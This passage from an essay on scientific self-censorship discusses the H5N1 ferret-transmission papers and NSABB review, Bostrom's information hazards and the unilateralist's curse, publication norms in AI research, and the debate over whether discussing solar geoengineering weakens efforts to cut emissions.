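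The Fink report, which followed later that year, supplied something closer to a definition. It listed seven classes of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carries them out or publishes them in full:

- making a vaccine ineffective
- making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- making a pathogen more transmissible
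- changing which species a pathogen can infect
- helping a pathogen escape detection
- turning a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee wanted review to begin in the laboratory, because by the time scientists submit a paper, they may already have told colleagues about the work or presented it at a conference. About 400 American institutions, mostly universities, already had biosafety committees that examined genetic engineering proposals. Under the plan, these committees would also look for the seven classes of experiments and refer difficult cases to a national committee.

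The National Academies recommended that journals govern publication themselves. The committee described open communication as one of the most powerful norms in science, and accepted that withholding methods would prevent others from challenging a result. It also opposed an official category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It thought a vague category that deterred researchers from studying defences was a bigger risk than accidentally publishing something dangerous.

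It also proposed an advisory board of scientists and security experts that would comment on manuscripts when asked. The government set one up as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members took the oath on 30 June 2005 (NSABB transcript, 2005). The board could advise journals but had no power to stop them from publishing.

### What the journals refused

On the new board's first day, Campbell reported how journals had handled papers they reviewed for security risks. The American Society for Microbiology had examined more than 500 manuscripts on the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly, and had withheld none. *PNAS* had received more than 100 papers involving the agents thought most suitable for bioterrorism, and until that spring it had not refused, delayed or changed any of them. The *Nature* journals had sent out several papers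 for security assessment, but this had not changed any decisions. Campbell believed the same was true of *Science* but had not yet checked.

The exception at *PNAS* was a 2005 paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu that estimated the effects of a toxin attack on the milk supply. According to Campbell, the Department of Health and Human Services had advised against publication, but Wein said he had received no such answer. The reviewers approved the paper. The department contacted the journal's publisher only after a reporter called the department. The journal held the paper briefly while it talked to officials, then published it.

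A record of no refusals might mean that dangerous papers are rare, that editors set the bar for refusal too high, or that the most worried scientists never submitted anything. Lewis and colleagues mention stories that circulated after the mousepox paper about researchers who had destroyed their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published. If the stories are true, the strictest self-censorship happened in laboratories and would not appear in journals' records.

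Security review was also limited to a few publishers. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on dual-use research, reports a survey of 400 randomly chosen life science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7 percent had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 percent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term. The microbiology society had a strict policy, but it covered only pathogens on the government's list, so Wimmer's paper would probably have passed.

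### The bird flu papers

H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them. By February 2013, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, because people with mild infections often go untested. But a version that spread easily between people could still be catastrophic, and nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve into one.

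In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, an analysis of the dispute, quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had independently produced a different virus that also spread between ferrets. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government had paid for both projects.

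The NSABB reviewed the papers that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also urged the government to find a secure way to share the missing details with people who needed them. The advice was not binding, but both journals delayed publishing the papers. Leading flu researchers paused work of this kind while the argument continued.

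In February 2012, a WHO panel of flu and public health experts recommended publishing both papers in full. The researchers presented new data at the meeting and revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked the NSABB to review them again. The board met on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 votes to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

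The board's majority thought the revised papers did not give anyone an immediate way to cause harm, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. It also thought Fouchier should leave out any further information that would make such a virus possible. The majority cited unpublished evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in nature, which made knowledge of the mutations look more useful. The board had also received a classified briefing, so outsiders could not check everything behind its change of mind. Kawaoka told Scientific American in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the researchers had been able to explain how few mutations circulating viruses would need.

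The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's virus spread between ferrets and appeared to be as deadly as its natural parent, so the paper could help someone do harm in the near future. They therefore disagreed with the majority about a fact as well as about values. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) describes Fouchier's findings in terms much closer to the majority's view: the virus spread less easily than seasonal flu and made ferrets less ill. That description is hard to reconcile with what he had said in Malta, which suggests that some of the original alarm came from his own account. But the ferret experiments could not show how the virus would behave in people. One dissenter also complained to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that the second review had been flawed.

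### Whether to print the details

Supporters of publication thought health officials could watch for the mutations in wild birds, farm animals and patients. Each mutation Fouchier found already existed in some natural virus, though no known virus had all of them. The dissenting board members replied that natural viruses might gain the same ability through other mutations, and that a list of laboratory mutations could distract people from more important ones. They also said that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread. Kawaoka partly agreed, and suggested that surveillance should look more for the abilities that mutations give a virus than for particular mutations. The list was probably useful, but more for research into what mutations do than for early warning.

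The argument about vaccines was a less convincing reason to print every detail. The majority thought the papers could help governments decide which vaccines to stockpile and which strains to base them on. But a government could learn from the conclusions alone that H5N1 might become transmissible between mammals, and the board had been willing to publish those from the start. Only laboratories that choose vaccine strains or test drugs needed the exact mutations, and they did not need to get them from a public journal.

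To share the details privately, somebody would have to decide who qualified, pay for a secure archive and persuade other countries to accept the rules. Under an international agreement on pandemic flu, countries that supply virus samples are entitled to share in the benefits of the research. The WHO panel feared that withholding results would conflict with this agreement, and countries might then have stopped sending samples. In the end the NSABB majority also worried that the United States would appear to be hiding useful health information from the rest of the world.

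These obstacles were serious, but selective sharing was impossible in 2012 partly because nobody had built a system for it in the preceding ten years. In 2002, participants at a workshop in Monterey, California, had proposed password-protected websites for sensitive results, with fines for leaks. Campbell had discussed the difficulties with the NSABB in 2005, and in March 2012 the board was still calling for a workable system.

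Opponents of publication argued mainly that copying an experiment takes less skill than inventing it. Supporters answered that repeating this work would still take considerable expertise. How reassuring that is depends on who might misuse the work. Lewis and colleagues point out that a sophisticated state could probably find such results for itself, so withholding them does little to stop it, while many less capable people might never get past the first step without help. The Congressional Research Service found no accepted way to estimate the probabilities on either side. Fouchier's paper mattered because its possible harm was so large that even a small increase in risk might outweigh the benefits to surveillance.

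### Why review at publication came too late

By the time the NSABB gave its advice, Fouchier had announced his result, a second laboratory had a similar one, and newspapers had reported which kind of experiment worried experts. Lewis and colleagues warn that secrecy at this stage can backfire, because a public dispute draws attention to the information and shows people with bad intentions where to look. The government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* had drawn attention to information about the hydrogen bomb in the same way.

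Authors also have little reason to agree to withhold methods once the work is finished. Breit's physicists could expect to publish eventually, but nobody could tell Fouchier when H5N1 would stop being dangerous. Authors refused by one journal could try another, perhaps in a country with no policy on such papers. *Nature*'s editors commissioned their own risk assessment of Kawaoka's paper. It favoured full publication, and the editors then decided not to consider redacting key details from any future paper.

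Reviewers at this stage also compare each paper with what is already in print, and almost every paper adds only a little. Jackson counted four earlier papers that had reported similar effects in a related virus. Wimmer relied on a sequence that had been public for two decades. Each decision to publish can be reasonable even if the papers together reveal far more than any editor would have agreed to print at once.

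The Fink committee had foreseen much of this. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments plainly fell into two of its seven classes, since they made a pathogen more transmissible and changed how it spread between species. But when the two scientists submitted their papers, the government still had no working system for reviewing such experiments in advance, and the NIH learned only from the manuscripts that it had paid for dual-use results. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) write in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that scientists largely ignored the issue until the H5N1 dispute.

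In the same week as the board's reversal, the government issued a policy on reviewing research before publication. The NIH then checked 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins and found 10 that needed special precautions, 7 of them on influenza. Ten projects are few enough to manage, and a funder can still change an experiment before it is run.

Early review can fail too. The researchers told two Australian committees that the mousepox experiment might produce a virus lethal to mice, though they thought this unlikely. Both committees approved it, and neither raised anything beyond the usual precautions for containing the virus. Rules tied to government funding also miss privately funded research. In 2018 scientists funded by a drug company published the synthesis of horsepox, another relative of smallpox. *Horsepox* (Coyne 2018) introduced a new round of the same argument about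 publication.

Defenders of openness say stricter rules would have greatly harmed research. Paul Keim, a geneticist who helped investigate the anthrax letters, said his team could not have developed its method for telling closely related strains apart if the anthrax genome had been secret. Campbell warned that rules in one country would drive research abroad. Mandatory security review before publication would also have brought American research under export controls, so a university might have needed a licence before a foreign student could work on a project.

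The best example of the harm withholding can do came in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence until someone could develop a treatment, which also kept most other laboratories from working on one. When the team eventually shared the bacteria, other scientists found that the sequence was less unusual than reported and that existing antitoxins did neutralize the toxin in their tests. Secrecy had delayed this correction. But the scientists who made it had received the bacteria privately, so the case supports sharing dangerous results with competing laboratories more than it supports publishing them to everyone.

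## Who should decide whether to speak: information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

Szilard, the H5N1 reviewers and the discoverers of the botulinum toxin all had to judge whether spreading a true finding would do more harm than good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of risk an "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011), defining it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it.

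### Data, ideas and attention

A data hazard lies in specific details that could serve as a recipe, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all a capable person needs to work out the rest. Revealing an option or demonstrating that something is possible carries this second danger.

An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that is already public. An enemy has to search through many ways of doing harm to find an effective one, and experts who announce what frightens them most shorten that search, even if they give no technical detail. Lewis and colleagues give two examples: Japan inferred from the treaty against biological weapons that Western governments thought such weapons useful, and al-Qaeda began a biological programme because Americans were worried about bioterrorism.

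One publication can create several of these hazards. The 2018 horsepox paper described a method, and *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) points out that journalists then spelled out what the method implied.

Because attention hazards cover public facts, a cautious person could use them to justify silence about almost anything. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI models can help people with little biology training match or beat experts on computer-based tasks. The paper calls this result an attention hazard but reports it anyway, without operational details, because hiding it would have made safeguards harder to design. More caution can leave the size of the real danger very uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this has happened because researchers often test whether AI helps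 with harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, partly because of information hazards and partly because of weapons law.

Bostrom thinks that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, and that secrecy has often served insiders. He also lists a "signaling hazard", in which able researchers avoid a subject that attracts cranks and society loses the research. But scholars tend to favour their own field, so one response he considers is to give outsiders a say in what the field pursues.

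### Ten scientists, one discovery

Even unbiased scientists will publish too much if each can decide alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose that ten scientists have each made the same discovery, and that publishing it would do harm, with a true value of −1. None of them knows this value, so each estimates it with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A scientist publishes if the estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. The probability of that, *p*, is about 16 percent.

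If each of *n* scientists independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging that publication would do more good than harm, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.16, that chance is about 50 percent for four scientists, 82 percent for ten, and 97 percent for twenty. This happens even though none of them is selfish or reckless and their estimates are right on average. The highest estimate determines whether the work is published, and among ten scientists it averages about +0.5, although the true value is −1.

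Now suppose that publication would do good, with a true value of +1, and that any one of ten reviewers can block it. A reviewer wrongly objects if the error in their estimate is below −1, which again has a probability of 16 percent. At least one reviewer therefore blocks the paper about 82 percent of the time. The same calculation counts as much against letting one person block publication as against letting one person publish. Bostrom and colleagues compare people with this blocking power to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, any of whom can veto a resolution.

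The two errors, wrongly publishing and wrongly blocking, are equally likely but may not be equally harmful. Nobody can take back a published method, while a blocked author can often wait or go to another journal. Warnings are an exception, because even a short delay can make them useless. The choice of journals also weakens censorship, since an author who can try ten needs only one editor to say yes, which recreates the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the journal editors' agreement of 2003 may have helped to lift the curse, though few journals adopted such policies.

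### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". People who could each act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse if everyone did the same. In their simple model, the case for this rests on four premises:

- One person's decision settles the matter for everyone.
- All of them want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is.
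- Their errors are independent and do not lean towards either speech or silence.
- All of them will follow the principle.

If these conditions hold, the scientists can comply in several ways. They can share their evidence and reasoning. If they cannot communicate, each can require a higher estimate of the value of publishing before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad discoveries are equally common, the best threshold for four scientists is 1 instead of 0. When the true value is −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance of publication from 50 percent to about 9 percent. When publication would do good, with a true value of +1, somebody still publishes 94 percent of the time.

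The scientists can also vote. Six or more of the ten in the example would wrongly favour publication only about 0.2 percent of the time. Those who are outvoted must accept the result but need not change their minds; the paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest scientist decide, would cut the risk of wrongful publication from 82 to 16 percent, because the outcome would no longer depend on the most optimistic of the ten.

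The least realistic premise is that scientists err independently. Colleagues read the same papers, and many had the same teachers. If the errors of any two scientists have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the ten wrongly publishes falls from 82 to about 54 percent, but the chance that a majority is wrong rises from 0.2 to about 8 percent. Shared errors therefore make the curse milder but make following the majority a much less reliable remedy. A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique of the principle, gives an extreme case in which 90 percent of a population take their opinion from one guru, so their agreement is no better evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

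A bias that everyone shares is worse, because neither voting nor averaging removes it. Scientists may lean towards publishing because their careers depend on it, or towards silence because colleagues punish those who speak. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would strengthen the bias in a group that already discourages people from acting alone. A taboo discourages people in this way, so anyone who uses the curse to defend a silence has to show that the silent people have weighed the question and are not simply afraid of each other.

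A taboo also makes it hard to pool judgments. Asking colleagues whether information is too dangerous to share may mean sharing it. An author can describe a genetic sequence in general terms and ask whether to print it, but can hardly ask about a dangerous idea without giving it away. For people who cannot consult each other, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how a majority would vote. That works only if people can guess what their colleagues think, and silence is poor evidence of it. When Crutzen was deciding whether to publish in 2006, he could not assume that every climate scientist who had stayed quiet would have voted against publication.

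It is also unclear who should vote. A vote limited to those able to act leaves out scientists who thought the work was wrong and so never learned to do it, along with everyone else the decision affects.

Partial compliance achieves little. If five of the ten scientists promise to hold back and the other five decide alone, somebody still wrongly publishes 58 percent of the time, and the five who kept quiet have given up the credit. Joliot insisted in 1939, for a similar reason, that any pact cover every capable laboratory. His group's interest in patents also shows how easily the premise that scientists act purely for the common good can fail.

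### Useful dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most obvious objection to deferring to the group, which is that it could have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Galileo and Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who urged doctors to wash their hands. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded in a 2013 draft that their principle could be read as telling Galileo to obey the Church. The essay argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, from loyalty to fear of punishment. Those who want someone to hold back should therefore point to a specific harm rather than a general rule.

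In reply, Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember lone actors who were right better than those who were wrong. Their example of one who was wrong is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. They also argue that scientists are less deferential than they were in Galileo's time, and now win prizes for being first.

The dissenters in these examples mostly revealed facts or issued warnings. Galileo's astronomy did not help anyone build a weapon, and his opponents could have refuted him if he had been wrong. But a mistaken decision to publish a recipe may kill people before anyone can correct it. The objection is therefore convincing for warnings and much less convincing for recipes. Another comment on the essay recommends thinking alone but acting together. That is good advice for actions such as releasing rabbits,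 but it doesn't settle how much of one's thinking to share when speaking is the dangerous act.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. The curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, which lack such safeguards. Armstrong counts research on more dangerous flu viruses among the extreme risks and says its defenders relied on reviews designed for ordinary science.

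### Applying the curse to biology and AI

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the synthesis of horsepox virus was an example of the curse, since work best left alone will go ahead if only one scientist in a hundred pursues it. If each of a hundred scientists has a 1 percent chance of making that mistake, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. But *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* argues that the experiment only demonstrated what experts already assumed was possible. If so, the paper did little harm, and there was no mistake for the curse to explain. Applying the curse therefore requires a separate judgment of the publication's value.

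Lewis and colleagues regard information as most dangerous when it supplies the hardest missing piece of a weapon or replaces some other resource that an attacker lacks. They also recommend caution when the size of the danger is uncertain, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

AI researchers took up the question in the late 2010s. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested assessing the risks of some papers before publication and sharing some results only with trusted organizations. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that withholding it was futile.

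Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that OpenAI's critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can write a fix within weeks and send it to everyone. People's habit of trusting a familiar voice is harder to fix, and criminals had already exploited it by using AI to imitate a chief executive by phone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that openness is less often the safer choice in AI than in computer security.

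They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is close to the principle of conformity and has the same weakness. The question is useful for a field that is writing its rules, but a laboratory that follows it may make a sacrifice that protects nobody if its rivals publish anyway, as the students did.

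Most AI researchers still decide for themselves. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 57 percent of them the authors acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15 percent reported any specific countermeasure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee of at least three people, including someone from outside the study, should approve every decision to withhold a result. The members would sign a public log to keep researchers from using "infohazard" as an excuse to hide whatever they liked. The risk of wrongly restricting a paper would depend heavily on the voting rule. For a paper whose true value is +1, it would be 40 percent if any one of three members could restrict the paper, and 7 percent if it took two votes.

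In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies would not publish their methods. The statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled financial markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

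Consultation was practical here because the two companies could identify each other and had an authority to turn to. But attackers also learned from the warning that there was something to find, and two independent discoveries suggest that a third is likely. Withholding the methods can therefore only provide time to replace the vulnerable systems, which both companies plan to do in their own networks by mid-2027.

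## Fear that talk will weaken effort: solar geoengineering before 2006

Climate scientists who kept quiet about solar geoengineering worried that people who knew of a way to cool the planet would make less effort to stop heating it. They were not trying to keep the method secret. Official American reports had discussed reflecting sunlight in 1965, 1983 and 1992.

### Reports that few people followed up

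Scientists hoped to control the climate long before they worried about harm to it. In 1901 the Swedish meteorologist Nils Ekholm thought that people might one day regulate the climate by burning fossil fuels to prevent another ice age, according to *Where does the story begin?*, a chapter of the sociologist Julia Schubert's history of climate engineering. During the Cold War, American military agencies secretly explored "climatological warfare" and Russian scientists proposed schemes of planetary engineering, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*.

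In *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), President Lyndon Johnson's Science Advisory Committee warned that carbon dioxide could change the climate harmfully. The committee suggested spreading reflective particles on the oceans and seeding high clouds, but did not propose burning less coal and oil. Schubert points out in *Years of fracture*, another chapter of the history, that deliberate intervention was the only remedy the committee offered.

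Later reports were more cautious. In 1977 a National Academies committee found no "practical, plausible, and reliable" way to make the Earth more reflective. In 1983 another committee listed four possible responses to warming: produce less carbon dioxide, remove it from the air, change the climate to offset it, or adapt. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the same report that cooling technologies, perhaps using particles in the stratosphere, might become economical within decades. *Can we delay a greenhouse warming?* (Seidel and Keyes, 1983) was the Environmental Protection Agency's own assessment. According to Ina Möller's summary for SRM360, the agency judged major emission cuts politically and economically unfeasible, carbon removal too expensive and stratospheric sulphur too uncertain, which left adaptation. The 1992 National Academies report stressed how cheap some geoengineering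 might be, but recommended only research, not deployment.

Few officials took up the recommendation. In *Confronting the crisis*, Schubert searched a database of US government documents and found only seven from 1997 to 2006 that mentioned climate engineering. The database holds more than 29,000 documents on climate change from 1994 to 2020. One early mention came from Stephen Schneider, a prominent climate scientist who had warned in 1974 that climate control would be "a hazardous venture". In 1997 he attached the 1992 recommendations to his testimony at a congressional hearing.

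Scientists were nearly as quiet. Möller observes in *The Emergence of Geoengineering* that the few who wrote openly about the idea in the 1990s cautiously asked whether anyone should or could do it. Govindasamy Bala told SRM360 that in 1999, when he and Ken Caldeira were starting one of the first climate-model studies of dimming the sun, Caldeira said the paper would either be forgotten or be celebrated in the distant future.

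Scientists who remember a taboo describe an atmosphere rather than punishment. None of the five contributors to SRM360's collection mentions losing a job, a grant or a friend over the subject. The main effect may have been that research went unfunded. Even after 2006, some senior managers at American science agencies wanted to fund research but could not act "without political cover", according to *The Need for Climate Engineering Research* in Issues in Science and Technology. A scientist who foresaw this would have had good reason to work on something else, and so would have had no persecution to report.

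### Why the subject went quiet

One explanation is that scientists avoided the subject on purpose. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) says the scarcity of research was "not accidental" and lists four concerns that many scientists shared, among them that people might see geoengineering as a substitute for cutting emissions. In *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner likewise recalls a wide consensus, lasting most of thirty years, that manipulating the climate would be a bad idea. But scientists can agree that something is a bad idea and still discuss it freely, and both descriptions date from after 2006.

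Schubert puts more weight on a change in what people thought climate policy was for. The environmental movement of the 1960s and 1970s had made people wary of technological control. Climate change became a major political issue in the late 1980s, and Congress went from four hearings on it in 1987 to 21 in 1989. Politicians treated it as a pollution problem, and the usual answer to pollution is to emit less. Möller makes a similar argument, drawing partly on work by Jeremy Baskin. Since the 1970s environmentalists had mostly tried to reduce human influence on nature, whereas geoengineering would add a second human influence to counteract the first. On this account, nobody had to enforce a rule against discussing geoengineering, because it already looked like the wrong kind of answer.

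The subject also had military associations. American forces had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War, and the government cut funds for climate modification in the early 1970s. In the late 1990s one of the best-known advocates of geoengineering was Edward Teller, who had urged Fermi to delay publication in 1939 and later helped design the hydrogen bomb. In *Global Warming and Ice Ages*, Teller, Wood and Hyde discussed the prospects for "physics-based modulation" of the climate. Hyde worked at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The first climate modelling of the idea also came from Livermore, and Crutzen noted in 2006 that nobody else had yet done any. Scientists there may have had less reason to fear disapproval from environmentally minded colleagues.

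Or perhaps nobody in power wanted the research. Schubert writes that in the 1980s and 1990s people thought climate change was complex but containable. Talk of tipping points and climate emergencies became common only in the early 2000s. The United States government was also unwilling to do much about warming, so it would have had little use for a backup plan. It declined to commit to clear emission targets in 1992 and rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001.

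The timing helps distinguish these explanations. When funding dried up in the early 1970s, no country had a climate target that geoengineering could undermine, so fear of weakening emission cuts cannot explain the first decline. Vietnam and environmentalism explain it better. By the 1990s, the fear had a clearer basis, because governments were negotiating over cuts and some economists were presenting geoengineering as a way around them. William Nordhaus wrote that research on it "may well be the best investment". Schelling argued in 1996 that geoengineering "involves just spending money" and would turn a complicated system of regulation into a question of who pays. Schubert thinks such writing explains why so many supporters of climate action rejected geoengineering outright.

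In the 1990s some people worried that even talking about adaptation, such as sea walls and hardier crops, would undermine emission cuts, as SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* recounts. But American policy documents discussed adaptation throughout the period and hardly mentioned geoengineering, so this worry cannot fully explain the silence about geoengineering. It probably led climate scientists to discourage a subject that was already unfashionable, had military associations and had no one asking for it.

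### The moral hazard argument

Economists use "moral hazard" for the tendency of insured people to take less care. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, explain how the legal scholar Albert Lin applied the idea to geoengineering. The public is like a policyholder, and a government that studies geoengineering is like an insurer. To justify silence, the argument has to establish four claims:

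- People will hear about solar geoengineering.
- They will believe that it works.
- They will therefore support smaller cuts in emissions.
- Scientists can prevent this by keeping quiet.

Most people still have not heard much about solar geoengineering. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) report a 2024 survey that asked Americans whether some experts consider various technologies promising. Two of the technologies were invented. Among respondents who had not just read about solar geoengineering, only about 20 percent identified the release of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere as a technology that some experts consider promising. In Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's sample, 57 percent claimed some knowledge of climate interventions, but people may overstate what they know. A defender of silence can reasonably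 answer that officials and fossil-fuel companies, who pay closer attention, matter more than the wider public. But silence then looks less useful, since the president's advisers had told him about the idea in 1965.

Hearing about a plan to put sulphuric acid in the stratosphere can also worry people. After reading a balanced description, Antoan and colleagues' respondents had less confidence that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, and worried more that the world would end up deploying unproven technologies with harmful consequences. But that description mentioned the risks, and an oil company would probably describe the plan differently. Gardiner complains that those who call geoengineering cheap usually count only the cost of delivering the sulphur.

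Even people who believe in the technology might want larger emissions cuts. They may conclude that the problem is worse than it looked if scientists are seriously considering something so drastic, which researchers call the "clarion call" effect. A fall in support for cuts would not necessarily be a mistake either, since a homeowner with good fire insurance can sensibly spend less on sprinklers. But the comparison with insurance is flawed because solar geoengineering leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, where it goes on acidifying the oceans. A generation that relied on the particles and kept emitting would leave its descendants with more carbon dioxide and oblige them to maintain the particles. Gardiner thinks people in rich countries are especially open to arguments that excuse this, a danger he calls "moral corruption".

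The claim that silence would help is the weakest of the four. Solar geoengineering had been discussed in print for decades, and climate scientists who avoided the subject left others to describe it, including economists who emphasized how little it might cost. Their avoidance also held back the research most likely to expose the faults of solar geoengineering. The experts who wrote in 2009 thought its effect on emissions policy would depend largely on what the research found, and declined to predict whether that effect would be good or bad.

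Gardiner replies more persuasively that research programmes create institutions with an interest in continuing, and that big projects tend to get finished once started, so the best time to stop one may be before it begins. Any government that wants to act alone can also use published results. These are serious objections to a large research programme, but they give scientists much less reason to avoid the subject in conversation or in print. The silence was supposed to protect emissions cuts, yet between 1990 and 2005 global carbon emissions rose by almost 30 percent and American emissions by just over 20 percent. We can't know whether they would have risen faster if scientists had talked openly about geoengineering.

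### What happens when people hear about it

Experimenters can test part of the argument by giving a random half of their volunteers a text about solar geoengineering and then asking everybody about cutting emissions. But any text about the climate may change people's answers, and volunteers who guess the purpose of the study may try to please the researcher. People can also support a policy in a survey without giving anything up.

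Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried to deal with all three in March 2022. They recruited 2,500 Americans for a study of "current topics" and kept the 2,284 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read about abortion and gene editing, plus one further text about either racism, climate change and ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or climate change and solar geoengineering. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions on the texts, which they could keep or give to one of three charitable funds, one of which worked on climate change. They could also click on links to real petitions.

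| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about cutting emissions | Read about solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate fund | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average gift to the climate fund | 3.2p | 3.3p | 3.4p |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

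None of the differences between the geoengineering readers and those who read about racism was statistically significant. The closest to significance was a 0.08-point fall in support for a carbon tax, after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo argued that any effect must be negligible, because their test ruled out a change of 5 percentage points in the share of people giving to the climate fund. That limit is rather loose, since only about 15 percent gave in the first place and a fall of 5 points would mean losing a third of the donors. Going by the standard error, the true effect probably lies between a fall of about 3 points and a rise of about 4. The study is good evidence against a large moral hazard effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

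In a much larger experiment, Merk and Wagner showed Facebook posts to about 340,000 people in the name of a large American environmental charity, and counted likes and newsletter sign-ups. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), some posts presented geoengineering as part of a sensible mix of policies and others dismissed it as "Big Oil's latest excuse". Posts that mentioned geoengineering mostly drew similar responses to ordinary posts about cutting emissions, except for some of the most extreme messages. The experiment measured behaviour outside a survey, but liking a post is a very small commitment.

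Antoan and colleagues surveyed 2,509 Americans in April 2024. Respondents read a message about the need to cut emissions, a balanced account of solar geoengineering, both, or neither, and then rated eight climate policies. All the estimated effects on support were positive and tiny. Reading both messages raised support by 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Among respondents who began with little or no concern about warming, the geoengineering text raised support by about 0.12 standard deviations. This is the opposite of what the moral hazard argument predicts, though the gap between this group and other respondents narrowly missed statistical significance.

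Two earlier experiments had found a clearer rise. In a German study of about 650 people by Merk and two colleagues, those who had learned about stratospheric particles were willing to spend more on offsetting carbon emissions. In the United States, Todd Cherry and colleagues found that information about solar geoengineering increased support for a carbon tax, mainly among people with egalitarian and community-minded views. Antoan and colleagues doubt the main analyses in both studies because those analyses adjusted for answers that people gave after reading the text. If the text had changed those answers, the adjustment could distort the results.

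The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a 2019 experiment in which Raimi and colleagues described geoengineering to Americans in three ways. Support for cutting emissions fell most among those who read that geoengineering was a "great solution" and that little more would be necessary. SRM360 reports that support fell only in this group, whereas Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo report that it fell under all three descriptions, though the drops varied in size and statistical significance.

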